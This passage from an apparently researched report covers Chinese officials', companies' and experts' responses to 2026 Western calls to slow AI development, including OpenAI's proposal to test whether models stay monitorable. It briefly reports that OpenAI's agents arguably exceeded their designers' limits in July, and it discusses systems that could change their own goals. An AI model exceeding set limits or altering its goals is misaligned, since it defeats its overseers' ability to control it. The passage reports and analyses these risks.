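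The technology press had become calmer and more detailed than in March 2023. *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*, from the WeChat account 機器之心, reports on an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 1 December. They wanted limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passed each new level of capability. The first test would be whether people could still monitor the model. The report explains these proposals at length, then lists questions OpenAI had left unanswered, including who would set the levels and who would check that laboratories obeyed them. It neither calls the essay a plot nor discusses whether Chinese companies should follow the same rules.

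### Whether Chinese companies or officials agreed

In the reports found, no Chinese company or serving official supports slower development. The closest statement from a senior leader came from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. In a speech that MIRI quotes, he warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to help write international rules. He did not ask for slower development, though less reckless competition might well lead to it.

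The foreign ministry gave the clearest official response to the calls of September 2026 when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question from Reuters on 16 September. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров* that Guo said fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition only hinder sensible global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. The site wrote in its headline that China had rejected the appeals, and in its summary that Beijing sees no reason for a pause and will continue "open, inclusive development of AI for the good of all". Only the words about development are in quotation marks, so the refusal to pause may be the site's paraphrase of Guo's answer. *Global Times* had published its criticism three days before the ministry's response, although officials may have advised the newspaper privately.

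Ten days later the ministry was asked about another American term, "super intelligence", which Washington had used for the subject of the two countries' new talks. A spokesman replied that China respected the American wording and that all sides could seek consensus, according to *КМГ: Пекин коментира американските изявления*, a China Media Group item in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The reply contains nothing about the pace of development.

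Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, was more direct. On 17 September he told the company's conference in Shanghai that American developers recognised the risks because only they knew how advanced their models were. He said Chinese developers could hardly perceive such risks yet and should speed up until they could, according to *放緩AI恐慌？華為狂打臉* on the Taiwanese site NOWnews. Zhou Hongyi had made much the same argument, with the same weakness, three and a half years earlier. Xu also had an interest in faster development, because Huawei makes AI chips and could not produce enough to meet domestic demand. But he named the security of AI agents as one of the company's priorities.

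Some Chinese developers and officials took precautions without endorsing a slowdown. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and limits on using another Chinese model, Kimi, for cyberattacks. A staged release delays public access to a finished model, but the developer can start training the next one immediately. In September 2026, the newsletter also reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss-of-control risks.

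The two best-known Chinese experts to reject a slowdown spoke at a forum in Hong Kong in December. One was Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018 and co-written the 2021 paper on the catastrophic risks of systems that improve themselves. He now said that development mattered most and that fears alone did not justify rules that obstruct it. SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, records his remarks. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so his opinion may carry weight in Beijing, but it is not government policy.

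The other was Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy. He wanted evidence and markets to determine the pace of development and advised people to ignore influential figures with interests of their own. According to 72news, in *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ*, he compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation. The comparison also supports calls to slow AI development, because regulators must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers and can ground the whole fleet after a crash.

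As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits set by their designers. The signatories of the pause letter had feared these systems, and OpenAI's agents had arguably exceeded such limits in July. Developers may not know whether a model is one of these systems until they have trained and tested it, so the exception could require some of the delay that Gao rejected.
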